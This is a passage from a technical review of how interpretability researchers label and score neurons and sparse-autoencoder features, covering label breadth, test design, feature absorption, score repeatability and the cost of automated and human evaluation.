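For ResNet-50, the labels based on SigLIP contain 4.68 concepts on average and reach a correlation of 0.377 on new images. The best of the earlier methods, which give one description per neuron, reaches 0.187. The extra concepts explain only part of this difference, because the earlier methods also chose their descriptions to fit only the strongest activations. The effect of adding concepts is clearer in a version without the step-by-step search, where every label has the same number of concepts. Its correlation was 0.355 with four concepts and 0.377 with five. With human labels, the correlation rose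 from 0.296 to 0.314. The fifth concept adds about 0.02, which is right at the tolerance.

Even the longer labels leave most of the behaviour unexplained, since a correlation of 0.377 corresponds to only about 14% of the variance in activation. Part of the score may also be due to using another SigLIP model to predict activations from the labels. With a model from a different family, the correlation fell to 0.296, still well ahead of the earlier methods. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neurons' real activations with the predicted ones, they recovered very little of the neurons' effect on the output. On a scale where always predicting the average activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the labels scored 0.07 and the best earlier method scored 0.02. They blame this partly on their labels and the model that made the predictions, but mostly on neurons that have no simple description.

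A short label doesn't prove that a neuron is simple. In one vision transformer, a newer type of image model, the labels contain fewer than two concepts on average. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because most of its neurons are either very easy or very hard to interpret. The procedure stops adding concepts early in both cases, because one concept is enough for an easy neuron and no concept helps explain a very hard one. The number of concepts in a label therefore means little without the label's score.

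### A separate label for each range

An alternative is to divide a neuron's activation range and label each part separately. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended a method that describes a neuron's strongest activations with a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog". They sort the neuron's nonzero activations into clusters by strength, usually five, and search for the formula that best fits each cluster. A formula fits well if the image regions it describes overlap closely with those where the neuron is active at that strength.

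They report that some activations, which they call unspecialised, are not tied to any particular concept. They also report neurons that show progressive specialisation, in which the concepts become more specific as the activation increases. A general label with a more specific one for strong activations would suit such a neuron, much as "monuments, especially the Golden Gate Bridge" might suit the bridge feature.

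Formulas can express conditions that weighted sums can't. "Bridge AND water" requires both concepts, whereas a weighted sum predicts some activation for either one alone. Their disadvantage is length. Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas with three concepts each leave the reader with 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways. La Rosa and colleagues themselves warn that a longer formula can raise the overlap score artificially, so they recommend further measures, including the share of the neuron's activity in a given range that the formula covers.

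Some evidence from language models supports separate ranges. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a neuron's activations for a given concept tend to form a bell-shaped distribution. Many neurons that respond to several concepts have a different average activation for each, with limited overlap between the distributions, so the strength of the response helps identify the concept. In other neurons the distributions overlap completely, so dividing the range would not separate the concepts.

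*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) divides examples by subject instead of activation strength. The method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five groups of similar texts and has a language model label each group. It gave labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles to a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had classed as possibly having a single meaning. Five nearly identical labels would suggest that one label is enough.

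To score a label, the researchers generated texts that fit it and compared activations on those texts with activations on ordinary ones. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, while OpenAI's single labels scored 0.64. The average PRISM label scored 0.65. Part of PRISM's gain over OpenAI comes from having more labels to choose from, since even the best of five labels taken at random from other neurons scored 0.65.

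The advantage disappeared for SAE features. In GPT-2 Small, the best of the five labels scored 0.57, the same as a competing method with one label per feature. In Gemma, a family of open models from Google, the best of the five scored 0.54 and the competing method scored 0.58. The five labels for the Gemma features were also the most alike of any tested, which suggests that these features need fewer labels. But with scores this close to 0.5, neither method's labels described the features well.

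A single label can also cover the whole range of activations, but Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on a wide selection of examples are less specific, though more sensitive, than labels based on the top examples. For instance, one feature studied by Quirke and colleagues responds to notes that document Python code throughout the upper 70% of its activations, and to all sorts of text below that. A language model that was given examples from the whole range described the feature as "Special characters and symbols used for various purposes". "Notes that document Python code" is a more useful label, even though it leaves out the weakest activations.

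### Counting activations or adding them up

The number of concepts a label must cover depends on what the label is supposed to account for, as an invented example shows. Suppose a feature is active 1,000 times in a collection of text: 20 times for the Golden Gate Bridge at strength 10, 180 times for nearby landmarks at strength 3, and 800 times for assorted other things at strength 0.5. Its total activation is 200 + 540 + 400 = 1,140.

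| What the feature responds to | Share of activations by number | Share of total activation | Share of squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 2% | 17.5% | 52% |
| Nearby landmarks | 18% | 47.4% | 42% |
| Assorted | 80% | 35.1% | 5% |

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" covers only 2% of the feature's activations by count, but 17.5% of its total activation. Adding nearby landmarks raises these figures to 20% and 65%. A one-concept label chosen to cover the most total activation would be "nearby landmarks", although the bridge produces by far the strongest responses.

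The number of activations matters to someone who sees only that the feature is active and wants to know what the text is about. In this example neither label would help them much, because the text is about something else 80% of the time. Knowing the strength as well solves most of the problem, because the text is always about the bridge at a strength of 10 and always about a nearby landmark at 3.

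Total activation is the better measure if a feature's effect is proportional to its activation. The curve-detector team roughly assumed this when it attributed 55% of a neuron's activity to curves. If so, each mention of the bridge has 20 times the effect of an assorted text, which agrees with Anthropic's view that the largest activations matter most, but over 80% of the feature's total effect still comes from texts not about the bridge. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar pattern in image neurons.

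Squared activation roughly measures how much a group of activations contributes to the SAE's reconstruction, because reconstruction error is a sum of squares. Rounding all 800 assorted activations to zero would remove 35% of the total activation but only 5% of the squared activation. This may be why Templeton and colleagues could discard weak activations with little effect on reconstruction. Their result does not show that discarding them had equally little effect on the model's output.

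The effect may not be proportional to activation strength. If activations below 1 had no effect on later layers, the assorted texts would not matter, and the bridge and the landmarks would account for 27% and 73% of the remaining activation. Testing whether a real feature behaves this way requires ablating its weak activations separately from its strong ones. Until that is done, a sensible label for this feature would be "Golden Gate Bridge when strong, nearby landmarks when moderate", with a note that 35% of its total activation is unexplained.

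## How can one test whether a label is too broad or too narrow?

A label is too broad if it covers texts on which the feature is inactive, and too narrow if it leaves out texts on which the feature is active. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". For this feature, the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

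Each mistake affects a different measure. The broad label has perfect specificity, because every text that activates the feature contains the word "stop". Its sensitivity is poor, because the feature is inactive on most uses of the word. The narrow label has the opposite problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to pets:

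| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It is the only one of the three measures that singles out the right label. (Papers that treat a label as a prediction of the feature's activity call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision", which swaps the usual names.)

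### Rating, simulation and detection

Perhaps the most common test is to show people a feature's top examples and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only specificity, so if the examples are all about pets, the label "animal" would do as well as "pet". Templeton and colleagues used a more demanding test for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, rating examples from its whole activation range, but they too rated only texts on which the feature was active.

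A rubric can penalize vague labels. The rubric for the language model judge in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) caps the specificity score of labels such as "sentence endings" at 2 out of 5, unless they name something more concrete that the examples share. This helps when the examples visibly have something narrower in common, but not when every example fits the label and the exceptions are among texts the judge never sees.

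Simulation, the method OpenAI used on GPT-2, includes inactive tokens and scores a label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. EleutherAI points out that this still favours broad labels. If a feature is active on only some uses of "stop", a model given only the label "the word 'stop'" will predict activity on all of them. The correlation can still be high, particularly if the test contains few uses of "stop" that leave the feature inactive.

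In detection, a language model uses the label to decide which whole passages activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 active passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 inactive passages chosen at random. In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Using both tests can show whether the model identified a passage for the right reason, since a label that captures only the topic may be good enough for detection but not for fuzzing. In practice, the model usually failed to identify wrong marks, even though EleutherAI had placed them at random.

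### Why a balanced test flatters a label

Detection and fuzzing tests contain a much larger share of active examples than ordinary text does. To correct for unequal numbers of active and inactive examples, EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each group. But this weights the two groups equally, however rarely the feature is active in ordinary text.

Suppose a language model uses a label to predict where a feature is active. It recognises 95% of the active tokens and wrongly predicts activity on 5% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 95%. If the feature is active on one token in 1,000, a million tokens of ordinary text give the following result:

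- The model recognises 950 of the 1,000 active tokens.
- It also predicts activity on 49,950 of the 999,000 inactive tokens.
- Only 950 of its 50,900 predictions, or about 2%, are correct.

The problem is less extreme for whole passages, because any of a passage's tokens could be active. If active tokens were scattered at random, about 3% of 32-token passages would contain at least one. With the same error rates, about 38% of the predictions would be correct.

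For even half of the predicted tokens to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. A small test cannot establish a rate that low. With 20 inactive examples, a model with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 36% chance of making no false alarms.

Some false alarms are the fault of the model that applies the label rather than of the label. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with neurons for which they had a good label and a record of which inputs it applied to. They made each label too narrow by removing half of those inputs at random, and too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A usable score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scores and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of neurons for which some of these scores fell, averaged over several image and language models:

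| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity alone (rating top examples) | 98.7% | 0% |
| Sensitivity alone | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half top examples and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random examples only | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed, including overlap and correlation on random examples. Correlation failed when half of the inputs were top examples, as they were in the tests by OpenAI and by Bricken and colleagues. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories instead of random additions and found essentially the same results.

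Most of the failures occurred because the neurons were seldom active. In a theoretical version of the test with ideal neurons, every score except specificity detected labels that were too broad if the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs. But if a feature is active on only one token in 1,000 and its label covers twice as many tokens, the label's sensitivity is 50%, while its balanced accuracy is still 99.95% because the extra tokens are a tiny share of all the inactive ones.

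SAE features are often active so rarely that a small random sample of text may contain no active examples. A tester can add active examples and then weight the results by how often the feature is active in ordinary text. Measuring a very low false-alarm rate still takes thousands of inactive examples.

### Harder negatives

One can also choose passages that don't activate the feature but are more likely to expose a bad label. Random passages seldom mention bridges or San Francisco, so they are a poor test of whether the label "Golden Gate Bridge" should have been "landmarks". EleutherAI proposed using passages that activate a similar feature, one whose decoder direction has a high cosine similarity with that of the feature under test. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, these might include passages about Alcatraz.

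EleutherAI left its results for this method in an appendix because it had not properly accounted for features that are active together. A passage chosen because it activates a neighbouring feature may also activate the original feature, and then it isn't a negative. A score on hard negatives also doesn't give the error rate on ordinary text, where near misses are much less common.

A language model can generate new test cases by writing texts that fit the label, as in PRISM. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose label on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, refers to instructions for web development. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

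*SAGE* (2025) tests labels with counterexamples. One feature in the language model Qwen3-4B had a label that covered all English contractions ending in "n't", but the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't". The revised label covers only "can't". *SAGE* uses this example to show the advantages of its own system, so the example doesn't indicate how common such errors are. EleutherAI ran the same kind of test on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, and a significant fraction of the labels did not yield texts that activated the feature.

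Testing a label on texts written from it favours narrow labels, whereas rating it against the feature's top examples favours broad ones. If the label is "'stop' after 'don't'", every text written from it will activate the feature, and the test will miss that "stop" after "won't" activates it too. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore score labels in both ways in *Semantic Regexes*. Labels that are too broad do badly when a model writes texts from them, and labels that are too narrow do badly when a model tries to recognise the feature's known examples. A label needs to do well on both tests, because a slightly narrow label can still pass the writing test and a slightly broad one can pass the recognition test.

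### Features that miss cases

Even the best possible label may fit some texts that don't activate the feature, because the feature may respond to some texts about a concept and not to others that a reader would consider equivalent. This inconsistency is hard to distinguish from a badly worded label when a test uses the label to find or write its texts.

Tian and colleagues separated the two by leaving the label out of their sensitivity test. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts (ten top examples and five sampled with more weight on stronger activations) and had it write ten new ones. In early trials, fewer of the new texts activated the feature when the prompt included automated labels, apparently because some labels were too general.

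They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. Most of these had high sensitivity. But 23 of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 responded to no more than a fifth of their new texts. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

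Some new texts might have failed to activate a feature because they didn't resemble the old ones. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with the feature's examples without knowing where the texts came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The results may be too favourable to SAE features in general, because the filtering probably favoured simpler ones. Individual sensitivity scores are also rough, because each is based on only ten new texts.

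### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting causes some of the missed cases. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, one feature often becomes several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature became two and then eleven in successively larger SAEs. The label "San Francisco" may suit the original feature, but it would be too broad for any one of the eleven.

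Splitting a feature is harmless if labels can express how the new features divide the concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features for words that begin with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Both are easy to label, and whether one feature or two would be more useful depends on the task.

Feature absorption is harder to deal with. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to respond to words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The direction of the word's feature included a component of the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the word's feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much first-letter information as the main feature would have.

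The model used this information. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at identifying the word's first letter. Ablating the feature had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. So the model represented the fact that "short" starts with S in the "short" feature, not in the feature labeled "starts with S".

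Absorption happens because SAE training favours low total activation. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" each contribute one unit to the model's activations, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features can reconstruct the sum with a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce its penalty by switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the general concept's feature was inactive whenever the specific concept was present.

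"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The tests covered only features for a word's first letter, because the right answer is known for every word. Most concepts have no known right answers to check against, so it is harder to find where a feature fails to fire when it should. The measure also counts a case only when one absorbing feature clearly dominates, so it probably misses some.

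People often notice that a label is too broad only when they compare two features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that is active on "state". Each feature's label fits its own examples, but together the examples suggest that the first feature covers every word beginning with "sta" except "state". An accurate label would have to include that exception, which the first feature's examples alone give no reason to add.

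### The number of active features

Sensitivity also depends on how many features an SAE allows to be active at once. Many recent SAEs use TopK, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features active on a text stayed active when the text was reworded.

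They varied k and the total number of features separately. For rare features (defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens), average sensitivity fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Increasing the total number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 changed sensitivity by only about two percentage points.

Allowing more active features makes each one less dependable because the scores around the cutoff for keeping a feature get closer together as k increases. A small change in wording can then push one feature below another. When the wording changed, features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their close competitors when the text is reworded. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with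 little effect on reconstruction.

Tian and colleagues found that larger SAEs have lower average sensitivity. The newer experiment suggests that size alone may not be the cause. It doesn't settle the question, because its largest SAE had about 12,000 features, while the largest in the earlier study had a million and used a different rule to decide which features are active.

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with fewer active features, while Huang and colleagues found more losses under rewording when more were active, so no value of k (the number of active features) obviously avoids both problems. Some losses under rewording are appropriate, however. If a feature responds to a particular word, a paraphrase that drops the word should deactivate it, and a good label would mention the word.

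### How repeatable are label scores?

Labelling involves many arbitrary choices, such as which collection of text to search, which examples to draw and which language model to use. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed these choices one at a time and rescored the same features. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a score called purity, which measures whether a feature's high activations are limited to the labelled concept.

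To measure repeatability, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the values for the small language model Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
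| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording the label had little effect on most scores, but drawing new examples from the same collection changed them almost completely. The poor results for different text collections are partly understandable, since a feature for computer code may behave differently on Wikipedia. But such a change in subject matter can't explain the differences between two similar collections of general web text or between two draws from the same collection.

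The feature rankings were also unstable, which suggests that low values in the table don't only reflect features being about equally good. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Averages were much steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, while individual features moved up and down.

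This matters for comparisons between SAEs, which often rely on such scores. In Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with several random sets of examples before interpreting any difference. These percentages are approximate, because they used only one scoring model and at most 267 features in each condition. A different scoring model could add further variation.

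### What a low score leaves open

Even a repeatable low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the scoring model made a mistake. *DECODE* is a system for telling some of these apart. Kim and colleagues applied it to an SAE with 16,384 features, each with labels from three language models and scores from three tests. Three experts, working separately, first looked for pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily and then judged whether the labels fitted the examples. When a label didn't fit, they decided whether it left out a pattern in the wording, left out a pattern in the context, or belonged to a "noisy" feature, one with no pattern to find.

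Each expert labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended those judgements to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues also sorted the features with a rule based only on scores and similarity thresholds. The rule classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, compared with between 67% and 87% in the experts' sessions.

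These percentages come from 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. One of the paper's authors decided the correct answers after reading a language model's suggestions, so they are not an independent standard. The classifier was also unreliable, scoring between 0.23 and 0.29 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, while the experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65. These features may have been harder than average, because the system picks out ambiguous ones for the experts. Even so, the estimate that close to half of the SAE's features are noisy is rough, because it depends mostly on the classifier.

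*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines a model trained to describe features. People reviewed 100 of its descriptions that an automated judge had scored at zero. Only 27% were real mistakes by the model. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5% and errors by the judge for 11%, and most of the rest involved features that were active too rarely to predict well.

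### What a high score justifies

A high detection score against random passages is good evidence that a label distinguishes the feature's active texts from ordinary text, which makes the label useful for finding features worth a closer look. The score doesn't show that the label is the narrowest one that fits. Testing that requires near misses or texts written to match the label. It also doesn't show that the concept is absent when the feature is inactive.

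A single score is also weak evidence that one feature is easier to interpret than another. If one scores 0.85 and another 0.80, testing them on new examples could easily reverse the order. An average over hundreds of features is more dependable if the researchers used the same procedure for all of them.

Even a perfect score does not show how the feature affects the output, and it applies only to the SAE tested. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point.

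## What does a deeper analysis cost?

A language model can label a feature from its top examples for a fraction of a cent, while the curve-detector study took a team of researchers months. Most analyses fall between these two, and the cost rises mainly with the number of times a model or a person has to examine the feature. The prices here are from 2026 and will soon be out of date, so the ratios between them are more useful than the amounts.

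### One label or several rounds of testing

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured what testing adds to the price of a label. Their system, InterpAgent, starts with an ordinary one-shot label. It then has a language model write 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, records the actual activations, and has the model revise the label where its predictions failed. After up to four revisions, the system ranks all the candidate labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. These are the average costs over 26 SAE features, with the small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini doing the work in both cases:

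| | One-shot label | InterpAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7.4 seconds | 176.3 seconds |
| Price | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

Before rounding, InterpAgent costs 34 times as much. That is still only about $6 for 1,000 features.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that GPT-5.4, the most expensive model they considered, would cost $0.124 per feature. This is probably too low, because they also estimate $0.002 for gpt-4o-mini, a third of the cost they measured. In their price list, GPT-5.4 costs about 67 times as much per token as gpt-4o-mini, for both input and output. If GPT-5.4 used as many tokens as gpt-4o-mini, it would cost about $0.41 per feature.

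The benefit of the extra spending is less clear. One of the revised labels ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with gpt-4o-mini. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first about 80% of the time. By that standard, the two stronger models' revisions were no better than their original labels, and gpt-4o-mini's were worse. This comparison is rough, because the revisions of a label tend to resemble one another. A fairer test would compare each original label with only its last revision and use a different model as the judge.

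Some individual labels clearly improved. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but did not mention that the feature responds to informal French. Texts written from that label activated the feature no more than the control texts did, while texts written from the best revision activated it far more. For another feature, every revision ranked below the original label, and the system reported that the feature seemed to have several unrelated meanings, a useful finding that a one-shot label would not have revealed.

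### Selecting features before labelling them

Another way to save money is to label fewer features. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) worked with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute directly to several later layers. For each feature, GPT-5.2 wrote a label from 40 top examples and GPT-5 mini scored the label. At OpenAI's January 2026 prices, labeling and scoring cost about $0.0235 per feature. Scoring used 86% of the tokens.

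In the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, a prompt produces 4,188 feature occurrences on average. Interpreting all of them would cost about $98, and interpreting the 100 most relevant would cost about $2.35. The $98 estimate is somewhat too high because it counts a feature again for every token on which it is active, although each feature needs to be labeled only once.

To find the most relevant features, Chen and colleagues compare the model's activations on a prompt with those on an altered version of it. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to". The right answer is "Arthur", and an altered version might use different names. Each feature gets the score

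score = change in activation × sum over later layers of (feature's direction · gradient)

The gradient measures how the model's preference for the right answer would change if the activations in that layer moved slightly in any direction. Suppose a feature's activation is 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and the dot products at two later layers are 0.06 and 0.02. Its score is the difference in activation times the sum of the dot products, or 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. Chen and colleagues keep the occurrences with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

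The gradient method scores every feature with one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas ablating the features one at a time takes more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt. On a single graphics processor (an NVIDIA A40), 2,000 prompts took about 24 hours with the gradient method (43 seconds per prompt) and 200 hours with ablation (six minutes per prompt). Ablation also ranked most features badly, because the transcoders contain so much redundancy that removing a single feature often changed nothing.

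The selection can go wrong in several ways. A feature that is equally active on both versions of the prompt scores zero, even if the model needs it to answer, so the result depends on how the researcher alters the prompt. A feature may also matter only in combination with others. Chen and colleagues therefore take the features just below the cutoff and measure

synergy = joint effect of two features − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

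This recovered a feature for tokens beginning with J, which strengthens the effect of a later feature for given names. Keeping 100 occurrences, but not 50, preserved a feature that is active on the "and" between two people's names.

The larger loss is that the selected features explain only part of the behaviour. With just the top 100 features, which cost $2.35 to label, Llama recovered about 35% of its usual preference for the right name over the wrong one. With 800 features, which cost $18.80 to label, it recovered 76%. The ranking is still far better than chance, since it would have taken about 4,000 randomly selected active features to match the top 100 on a related measure.

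The same features are often selected for different prompts. Across 2,000 prompts, Chen and colleagues selected about 4,400 different features in Llama. Labeling and scoring these would cost $103, compared with about $12,300 for the whole dictionary of 524,288 features.

Some features can be labeled without a paid model. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) read candidate tokens from a transcoder's weights. They look for tokens whose representations match a feature's encoder direction unusually well, and add tokens from the labels of earlier features that feed strongly into it. They then run each token through the model and keep those that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting labels are at least as good as those from existing methods, but the method does not work for features that depend on context. For those, the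 researchers trace which earlier tokens and features caused each response, group the examples by cause, and use a language model to label each group.

### The price of a whole dictionary

Suppose a large SAE has 12 million live features, meaning features that are active on at least some inputs. Multiplying the prices per feature gives the following totals:

| Analysis | Models | Price per feature | Price for 12 million |
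|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label | gpt-4o-mini | $0.0002 | $2,400 |
| Label with up to four revisions | gpt-4o-mini | $0.0061 | $73,200 |
| Label and score | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | $0.0235 | $282,000 |
| Label with up to four revisions | GPT-5.4 (estimated) | $0.124 to $0.41 | $1.5 million to $4.9 million |

Almost any research group could afford the first row, and a large company could afford all of them. InterpAgent would need 67 years to work through the features one after another, but it could process many at once, which would make time less of an obstacle.

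Human time is much harder to scale up. The experts who judged labels for Kim and colleagues spent about 50 seconds on each item. At that speed, one person would need about 83 working years to check 12 million labels. Spending a full day on each feature would take 48,000 working years.

### More features or more judgments?

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between examining many features briefly and examining a few thoroughly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, faced this choice when they compared how well people could understand the features of six image models. In a pilot, they collected human judgments on 80 neurons in one of the models, DINOv2, and calculated an average interpretability score. They then simulated cheaper studies by repeatedly drawing part of the data. The table shows how much the average varied from draw to draw:

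| Simulated study | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their judgments | 0.029 |
| 30 neurons, all their judgments | 0.014 |
| 60 neurons, all their judgments | 0.006 |
| 80 neurons, one image, one trial | 0.038 |
| 80 neurons, one image, three trials | 0.028 |
| 80 neurons, ten images, one trial | 0.008 |

Colin and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons matters more than the number of judgments per neuron, but the table only weakly supports this. They don't state how many judgments each simulated study used, so we can't assume the rows compare equal budgets. Taken at face value, dropping neurons appears to have done less harm than dropping judgments. The 60 neurons also come from the same 80 that supplied the reference score, which makes close agreement more likely.

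Basic statistics supports the conclusion better. If a study collects m judgments on each of n randomly chosen features, the variance of its average score is

B/n + W/(n × m)

where B is the variance between features and W is the variance between judgments of the same feature. With a fixed total of n × m judgments, the second term stays the same, and only more features can reduce the first. Suppose B is 0.01, W is 0.09 and the budget allows 240 judgments. One judgment on each of 240 features gives a standard error of 0.020, and ten judgments on each of 24 features give 0.028.

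When a decision depends on a single feature, the variance between features no longer matters. The standard error is then the square root of W/m, which is 0.30 for one judgment, 0.095 for ten and 0.019 for 240. Spreading the 240 judgments over 240 features would give a good estimate of the average but almost no information about the feature that matters.

Repeated judgments also remove only random error. If people took the curve neuron 3b:379 for a clock detector because of its top examples, asking more people would not correct the mistake.

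Simple human judgments are fairly cheap. In their main study, Colin and colleagues paid participants $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes of work. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. Those who passed the quality checks gave about 36 answers each, so each answer cost roughly eight cents.

### What a cheap filter misses

Researchers can also screen features before paying for a model to evaluate them. Jedryszek and Crook tried this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the features in the study are active at particular positions in the chain.

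Their filter uses three SAEs trained from different random starting points. They matched each feature in one SAE with its closest counterparts in the other two and called it stable if the average cosine similarity was at least 0.5. They reasoned that a feature that reappears in several SAEs is more likely to be interpretable.

They then evaluated the features with Paulo and Belrose's intruder test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and a feature passed if Claude picked the odd one out at least half the time. Testing each feature took about 40 trials spread over its activation range and cost $0.20 at a discounted rate. At that price, testing 12 million features would cost about $2.4 million.

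Jedryszek and Crook evaluated 141 features and found 17 interpretable, which is 8.3 evaluations per interpretable feature. A filter selected 17 features, nine of which were interpretable, reducing the number of evaluations to 1.9 and the price per interpretable feature from $1.69 to $0.33. With filter cutoffs between 0.35 and 0.70, the number of evaluations ranged from 1.6 to 2.8.

These savings don't include the cost of training two more SAEs, which would probably exceed the $28.76 spent on evaluating all 141 features. The filter makes more sense for a larger job. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that evaluating all 2,048 features in the dictionary would cost about $420 without the filter and $43 with it.

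The filter also missed eight of the 17 interpretable features, including some of the most interesting. Four features that respond to zinc-binding amino acids fell below the cutoff, although one of these had also narrowly failed the intruder test. So did a feature that responds to a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. Protein databases supported the labels of all five. The filter kept six of the seven interpretable features that respond broadly to one amino acid, but only three of the ten that respond to an amino acid in particular contexts.

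A simpler filter did better. It keeps a feature if at least half of the positions where the feature is active have the same amino acid. It selected 25 features, 14 of which passed, an average of 1.8 evaluations per interpretable feature. It also needs only one SAE. But Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after looking at these results, so it still has to be tested on new features.

Both filters may have succeeded partly because the test is narrow. A rule based only on the amino acids found the intruder in 36% of trials, and Claude found it in 34%. In this experiment, "interpretable" therefore mostly means that a feature responds consistently to one kind of amino acid.

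Saving money on the judge can also ruin a test. When Jedryszek and Crook limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, it found the intruder only 17% of the time for features whose meaning the researchers already knew, slightly worse than guessing. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time.

### Working in stages

A sensible way to combine these methods is to label everything cheaply and spend progressively more on fewer features:

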